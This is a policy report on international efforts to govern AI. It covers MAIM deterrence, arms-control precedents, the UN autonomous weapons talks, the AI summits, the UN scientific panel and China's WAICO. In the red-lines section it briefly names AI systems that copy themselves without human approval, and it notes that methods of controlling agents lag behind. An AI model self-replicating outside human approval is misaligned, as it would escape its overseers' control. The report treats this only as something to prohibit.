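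The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The formal procedure would therefore work only against a third country, and only if the two powers agreed. Either power could still use force without the council's permission, since the draft requires only credible evidence and, outside emergencies, an attempt at milder measures first. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could block any criticism. Scher and colleagues say their draft makes the threat of force explicit because deterrence is central to making the agreement work.

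Scher and colleagues also considered ways to make a government lose more by leaving the agreement. Chips could need regular licenses from several countries, or important data centers could be located in third countries that would seize them if the owner withdrew. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. The draft leaves out all these measures, partly to preserve the benefits of current AI. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for even this version.

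### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that governments deter a breakout by threatening to sabotage it, with or without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If China saw an American project approaching superintelligence, it might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally strike data centers with missiles. The United States would make the same threat against Chinese projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a government would act before its rival succeeded.

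One objection is that the penalty is too small. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. L in the formula above is then close to zero, so the threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotaging AI projects would be enough to deter a government from cheating. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI developers can return to a saved copy of a model after an attack, and their chips are spread over many sites. To deter a determined government, the attacker might have to threaten things other than AI projects, which would increase the penalty for cheating but also the risk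 of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage does not have to stop a project to be useful. Limited attacks would show a government's resolve and force its rival to spend money on defenses instead of research. If the rival pressed on and refused to talk, its intentions would be clear. They doubt that any state would continue after such a response. But this answer depends on the prospect of further escalation, which is what worries the critics.

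Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear signal to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that developers will approach this line gradually, and that superintelligence might follow too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between autonomous AI research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can work. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

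That comparison has limits, because a change in how a laboratory does its research is much easier to miss than a national blackout. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might overlook a real advance or attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would carry these risks, and that MAIM would reduce them by giving governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat that was supposed to obtain them.

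According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), enforcement by sabotage would also require laboratories to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from getting their models, but not so secure that rival governments could no longer watch and disrupt the laboratories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

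Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using the case in which the United States leads. China must expect to be disempowered (70 percent likely), China must respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. Even then, either side might attempt a secret breakout, so a lasting standoff would depend on verification. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

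### How the INF Treaty ended

The INF Treaty stayed in force after its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said its range was below the treaty's minimum of 500 kilometers. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly because it believed launchers at an American missile defense base in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

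The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but it consisted of the parties themselves and could not overrule either side. Meetings in 2016 and 2017 did not resolve the dispute. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the missile program, and in December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile container and launcher, but the Americans replied that this could not show how far the missile flew. The United States withdrew that August and tested a banned type of missile about two weeks later. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

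American intelligence had detected what it considered a clear Russian violation, but the penalties were small. The largest, ending the treaty, also released Russia from its obligations. The United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia, a delay that would be far too long for an AI agreement.

Distrust was only one reason the United States withdrew from the treaty. President Trump also complained that it left China free to build missiles that the United States could not. His administration may have wanted to punish Russia, escape the limit, or both, and withdrawing served either purpose. If a government left an AI agreement after accusing its rival of cheating, its motives would be just as hard to determine.

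### Trade penalties and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that trade measures can hold a demanding agreement together. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and in 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to them. Each country that joined left those still outside with fewer suppliers and customers, which made staying out more costly. Every UN member state eventually joined.

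The parties also dealt with a great power that failed to comply. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the deadline for ending production. It objected when the other parties moved to restrict its exports of the chemicals, but it had no veto, and the restrictions went ahead. Richer countries later made compliance easier by helping to pay for closing its factories, and production ended in 2000.

Downs and colleagues' argument about undemanding treaties partly applies here. Chemical companies found substitutes more cheaply than many had expected, and the United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if others did not. The parties also had an advantage in detecting cheating, because CFC emissions leave a trace in the atmosphere and a secret AI training run does not. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then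 cracked down.

The MIRI draft would deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries that stay out of the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. The threat could be powerful while so few companies supply these goods, but it would work less well against the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it has less left to withhold, and China is building its own industry. China could restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need, but that would give those manufacturers more reason to find other suppliers.

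### Who would judge an AI breach?

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a country or authorize force against it, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. Under the UN Charter, a country involved in a dispute should abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not cover sanctions or force. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the same weakness in the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, where states with vetoes can protect themselves and their allies.

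The UN Security Council may not agree even to investigate an alleged violation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate under the Biological Weapons Convention. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against. Russia's case was weak, but the United States could have vetoed the investigation even if the case had been strong.

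International courts generally need a government's consent to hear a case against it, and they cannot enforce their own judgments. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbors. The United States rejected the ruling and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

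Governments could instead let a technical body publish its findings without a vote by the accused. After a Russian veto ended a UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted in 2018 to let the treaty's own organization identify those responsible. Three years later, after the organization had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights. A similar body for AI could not force the United States or China to stop a training run, but other governments would find it easier to agree on sanctions if the accusation did not come from a rival. The two countries would first have to give up control over the body's findings, which the MIRI draft lets both keep.

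## The autonomous weapons talks and the power of one refusal

Any of the 128 governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons can block a decision, and after twelve years the talks have not produced a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China could block a decision.

### More parties, more vetoes

Each party to an agreement has to trust every other party that could hurt it by cheating. In the worked example above, a government needed to be two-thirds sure that its one rival would hold back. With four rivals that could each do the same damage, it would need to be two-thirds sure that all four would hold back, which means about 90 percent sure of each if they decide independently. With 127 rivals, the figure is 99.7 percent. In practice, most countries could break a weapons treaty without putting anyone in much danger, so governments worry about only a few.

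The number of governments that can veto a decision depends on the procedure. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a decision by objecting, though a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. If each government independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 98 percent for two governments and 28 percent for 128. Real governments influence one another, and few like to be the only one objecting, so the true odds may be better.

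The consensus rule also weakens the texts that pass. Suppose five states rate possible texts from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban), and the strictest they would accept are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 1. A majority could adopt a text rated 7, but consensus allows nothing above 1. The four more willing states could sign their own treaty at 6 without the fifth.

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW after it failed to agree on a ban, with treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2023 Russia complained that the cluster munitions treaty contained discriminatory restrictions that would harm its defense, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they found it too dangerous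 to keep a limit that Russia, their most threatening neighbor, had never accepted.

The CCW avoids that problem because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, but each of them has a veto.

### From informal meetings to a rolling text

After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in November 2017. Under the group's eleven guiding principles of 2019, people remain responsible for the use of these weapons, and international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, applies to them. The principles do not prohibit any weapon. At the 2021 Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations. Governments agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without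 deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported.

In 2023 the members asked the group to write a "set of elements of an instrument" but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, even though opponents had conceded nothing. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year and had to adopt its report by consensus. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complained that the members had committed themselves to a low level of ambition for three years.

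The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text," a draft he revised as the talks went on. He presented the final version to a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of the meeting. The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, require human judgment and control, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

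The draft text became shorter during the negotiations. Some participants in informal talks noted that it no longer contained language agreed earlier on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree," according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) still found that the draft captured much of the substance of the discussions. But Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had then demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were gone.

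Consensus applies to procedure as well, so a state can hold up the talks without arguing about weapons. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if other states restricted observers such as campaign groups. The members met informally instead, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Such disputes may also have made it hard to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In September 2026 Russia accepted the rules on condition that observers made no accusations against member states. Its delegate said the decision would otherwise be "null and void," according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session.

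### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the Review Conference to propose negotiating a binding treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. About 100 countries backed binding rules. After an all-night session, the conference settled on the two-year drafting mandate, which leaves the legal form open and again requires the experts to work by consensus.

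Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weaker outcome. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes it to Russian opposition but also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. JURIST blames both the United States and Russia. The consensus rule makes this hard to settle, because once one government objects, others that agree with it can stay silent.

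The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a "significant step forward." Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less satisfied, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the members have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

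### Votes that nobody can veto

Supporters of a treaty have also taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a nonbinding resolution over any government's objection. Each resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The table draws on UN records, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and two notices from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

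| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

On October 29, 2026, the committee backed another resolution with 163 votes in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These totals overstate support for a treaty, because a government could vote for either resolution and still oppose a ban. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views in a report. The 2025 resolution urged CCW members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations."

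Some states changed their votes over time, but Russia voted against every year and China abstained in both 2023 and 2025. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted no in 2025. India was one of five states to vote no in committee in 2023, but in the full Assembly in 2025 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The United States supported the first two resolutions and then voted against the third, joining Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

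Washington made the same switch on a broader resolution about military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 and arranged informal discussions in Geneva. It set no limits, so fear that others would cheat cannot explain the American vote, though a government may oppose discussions because it dislikes where they could lead.

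A government can vote against a resolution even when it accepts the principle behind it. The United States, Britain and France voted the same day against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, although all three had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

### What the main governments say

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons. It said they could be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors. In September 2026 its delegate said Russia did "not see any convincing arguments" for new restrictions. Russia accepts that humans should control the weapons, but wants to leave the form of control "up to states to decide."

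The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 and again favored voluntary norms at the 2026 Review Conference, in the same week that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Israel argues that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. India has called a binding treaty premature.

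China says it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what humans expect of them. The ban would cover only weapons with all five, so one with a working off switch would remain legal. Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China would give up very little. Downs and colleagues warn against treating such undemanding promises as evidence of cooperation.

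Treaty supporters want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Pakistan, which has often opposed its neighbor India on arms control, has called for a new CCW protocol. Egypt blamed the slow progress on some states' "misguided belief" that they could keep absolute dominance in these technologies. Austria argued in September 2026 that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

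### How a definition decides who gives up what

A broad definition of autonomous weapons would cover some that militaries have used for decades. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives into their source without an operator approving the strike. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would react too slowly. A country that relies on such weapons has an interest in a definition that leaves them out.

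Even the word "lethal" is contentious. China complained in 2023 that the Assembly's resolution confused lethal autonomous weapons with autonomous weapons in general. A system built to destroy radars or vehicles may not be designed to kill, but it will kill anyone inside them. Iran abstained partly because the resolution did not define its terms clearly, and Türkiye warned that the lack of agreed terms cast doubt on the next steps. The experts' 2026 text gives the members a common description, which should make it harder to use definitions to justify delay, but it does not settle which of these weapons a treaty should ban.

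### A weapon that changes without looking different

Verification would be difficult under any of these definitions. For example, a drone might carry a camera, an explosive charge and a processor running software that finds an object, identifies it as a tank and tracks it. In supervised mode, the drone sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. In autonomous mode, the software skips this step. The camera, the charge and most of the code stay the same, and an army could switch thousands of drones from one mode to the other with a software update.

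An inspector who examined the drone would therefore learn little about how its owner planned to use it. Reading the code would reveal more, but might also show the inspector's government how to disguise its tanks. And the owner could install different software after the inspector left.

Combat makes it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from those under human control. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so engineers have developed software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight toward a target a person has already chosen. Most governments would say a human still made the decision. But the same software could pick out a new target if the first one disappeared, and an observer on the ground could not tell whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

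Armies could keep tamper-proof records of each strike, including when the operator approved it, and show selected records to investigators afterward. But such records would expose military operations, and governments could still disagree about whether a hurried approval counts as human control.

These difficulties support the argument from distrust, but they have not been the main obstacle in Geneva. Governments were already refusing to start negotiating a ban before anyone had asked them to let foreigners inspect their weapons. In den Bosch's description of the agreed elements mentions no international inspections, and the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has none either.

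### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The summits have tried to get around the veto by asking governments to endorse non-binding texts. Governments that disagree can decline.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 governments, including the United States and China | Israel and India |
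| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 governments, including the United States | China and India |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Statement of principles | 35 of the 85 governments attending | The United States and China |

The organizers left Russia out of the first two summits because of its invasion of Ukraine. China gave no detailed public reason for declining in Seoul. In A Coruña, Spain, delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign joint documents. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, pointed more directly to distrust. He described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but unwilling to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

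That explanation would be more persuasive if the texts had contained real limits. The A Coruña principles covered matters such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Armies have their own reasons to want these, since a commander who cannot predict how a weapon will behave may lose troops to it.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague summit. Endorsing states say they will use military AI in line with international law, test it thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision before opening the declaration for endorsement in November 2023. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end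 of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration provides for meetings among its supporters, but not for inspections or penalties.

### Fear of cheating, or objection to the rule

Russia argues that the weapons are useful and that existing law is sufficient. These reasons have little to do with whether others would comply. Better inspections would not answer them, because Russia would lose weapons it wants even if every other country obeyed a ban. Israel also objects to new rules as such. India's position is less fixed, because it calls a treaty premature and could later support one without contradicting itself.

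American opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons has rested on both distrust and the weapons' perceived value. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, opposed a global ban partly because nobody could verify compliance and it expected Russia and China to break their promises. It also thought properly tested autonomous weapons could be lawful and valuable, which would be a reason to reject a ban even if every country obeyed it.

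Speeches are imperfect evidence of motives. A diplomat who expects a rival to cheat may talk about legal definitions instead, and one whose generals simply want the weapons may blame the rival. The proposals that governments have blocked are better evidence. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States and Russia could have let others negotiate a ban and then, without having to trust anyone, stayed out of it, as they did with mines and cluster munitions. They may have blocked negotiations to avoid the stigma that a ban would attach to their weapons or, in the American case, the difficulty of fighting beside allies who had given those weapons up.

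## AI summits, the United Nations and the Council of Europe treaty

Most agreements on civilian AI come from forums where no single government can stop the others from agreeing, so the consensus rule cannot explain why these agreements require so little. At the four general AI summits since 2023, a government that disliked the host's text could decline to endorse it. A majority in the UN General Assembly can outvote an objector, and the Council of Europe's treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Yet none of these forums has produced a rule that bars governments from letting a company train an untested model.

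### What governments signed at the four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and limited the agenda to frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They promised to study the risks together and called for "increased transparency" from developers, but set no date or threshold. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, separately agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release.

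The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting a limit on AI models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nothing were done to reduce them, for example if it could significantly help a terrorist group make a chemical or biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by then and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." China's government did not sign the ministers' statement.

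In February 2025 France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, energy and access to AI. About 60 governments and organizations, this time including China, said AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy." They acknowledged the companies' earlier promises but did not add to them or set any thresholds. Several companies had missed the deadline for their safety frameworks.

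The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Neither government raised the concern that other signatories might cheat, and the statement contained hardly any commitments they could have broken.

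Both countries were back among the endorsers in New Delhi in February 2026, when nearly 90 governments and international organizations backed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. On security, the declaration refers to "industry-led voluntary measures." Leading companies also promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. The usage data could help a labor ministry plan for job losses, but a foreign government would learn nothing from either promise about a dangerous unreleased model.

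| Summit | Signatories of the broadest text | Strongest promise on safety | Strongest promise on transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Governments will study the risks together | Governments encourage developers to be more open |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Governments will work on risk thresholds; companies will stop if they cannot keep risks below their own | Companies will publish safety frameworks |
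| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | General principle only | General principle only |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 | Voluntary measures by industry | Companies will share data on use |

The promises were strongest in Seoul and weakened as the number of signatories grew. Governments may have weakened the texts to win wider support, but the hosts' different priorities and the change of US president between Seoul and Paris could also explain the weaker promises. Britain's refusal to sign shows that a vague text can lose signatures too.

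Smaller groups were losing interest as well. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, France, in June 2026, but none mentioned the group's own Hiroshima reporting framework, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Meanwhile, domestic law was adding some duties for developers. California requires them to report certain incidents, and the EU's transparency rules for AI took effect in August 2026, although the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems by 16 months. Legislators were therefore willing to require some openness from companies at home, even though their governments would not promise it to one another.

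### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state. The resolution passed without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Negotiators had already made the project less threatening to the military powers by limiting both bodies to "the non-military domain" in a July draft (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025).

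The panel's main task is to summarize existing research in an annual report. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes the resolution's description of this report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." The panel is not an inspectorate, and its mandate gives it no obvious way to learn about test results that companies keep secret.

Even so, the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the members. It asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and on February 12, 2026, the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, the United Nations reported. Another 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. The American delegate,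 Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. The vote was about the panel's membership, so it does not show how many governments support or oppose international rules.

The panel's co-chairs, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. As Tanner and colleagues summarize it, policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. According to the report, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is also doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer between annual reports. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because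 they thought this would politicize the panel's evidence.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

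The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, not a negotiated agreement. They saw governments converging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if governments weigh its benefits against its risks and countries build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
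- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to meet.

Few governments would refuse to sign such a list, and signing it would not require any of them to change their conduct. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. Tanner and colleagues summarize a July 2026 discussion in which some participants thought the Dialogue gave developing countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The panel's experts serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on May 3 and 4,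 2027.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025, as leaders met in New York for the General Assembly, Ressa announced a public appeal for a much more demanding agreement. More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures, including Bengio, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI "by the end of 2026." A red line is something that no AI system may do, or that nobody may use AI to do, whatever the benefit. The organizers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval. The signatories also asked for "robust enforcement mechanisms," but left governments to choose the lines and design the mechanisms.

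Leaving the list of bans open helped people with different worries to sign, but it postponed the hardest work. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would be close to a promise that American and Chinese leaders had already made. A ban on self-copying systems would require a test for that ability, and somebody would have to run it on unreleased models in both countries. A ban on mass surveillance would restrict what governments do to their own citizens, so many governments might refuse it even if they could verify each other's compliance.

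Two days after Ressa's announcement, the White House's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized global governance of AI. European law already prohibits a few practices, such as government scoring of citizens' behavior, but only within the EU. By early December 2026, less than a month before the appeal's deadline, governments had not begun formal talks on a general list of prohibited practices.

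Campaigners renewed their appeal in Geneva, asking the co-chairs to include precautionary red lines in their summary, covering lethal uses of AI and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the co-chairs' four points of convergence is a prohibition. Ressa and Bengio, who had backed the original appeal, attended as chairs of a panel whose reports are not allowed to prescribe policy.

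### Who gets to write the rules

In 2024, an advisory body to the UN secretary-general counted the members of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none.

Those countries may have to live with the rules anyway. A bank in Nairobi that buys an American model gets whatever safeguards the developer chose, and a government that wants advanced chips must satisfy American export officials. When the Assembly voted on the panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked for "the fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance." Excluded states also argue that if they have no part in writing a limit, they have less reason to stop a company from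 moving forbidden work to their territory.

Governments and other groups also want different things from the rules. Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with computers, training and expertise) first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members are developing countries, so the ranking may be weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would choose. But it suggests that a treaty with only restrictions would disappoint many of the governments that the UN's supporters want to include.

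The case for starting with a small group is that AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. An agreement between the two would therefore cover about 90 percent of that capacity. Only two governments would have to agree to the terms, and they could let inspectors see sensitive equipment without showing it to 190 other governments.

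If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are divided in the same proportions, the remaining tenth outside the two countries is about two million chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, they could run some 60 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations. A small group of countries could begin an agreement without those that hold these chips, but an agreement that never included them would leave an obvious place to cheat.

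Existing small groups do not show that the approach leads to limits. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Its declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Some of the experts in the July discussion questioned what the partnership offered. Even friendly governments can worry about depending on the country that writes the rules, and the same experts noted that many members wanted reassurance that Washington would not cut off their access to American models. The US government had recently held up the release of one such model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

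### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an organization in response to these complaints. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, a common name for developing countries.

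WAICO's founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more states had joined by the time SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, listed the members in its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list includes Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, but not India or any G7 country.

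A council will make the organization's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the organization's purpose is to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. It plans to train officials and engineers, arrange joint research, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and support the UN's work. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a state television report posted on the Chinese local news site 海口网, assures prospective members that joining will not unnecessarily restrict their AI development.

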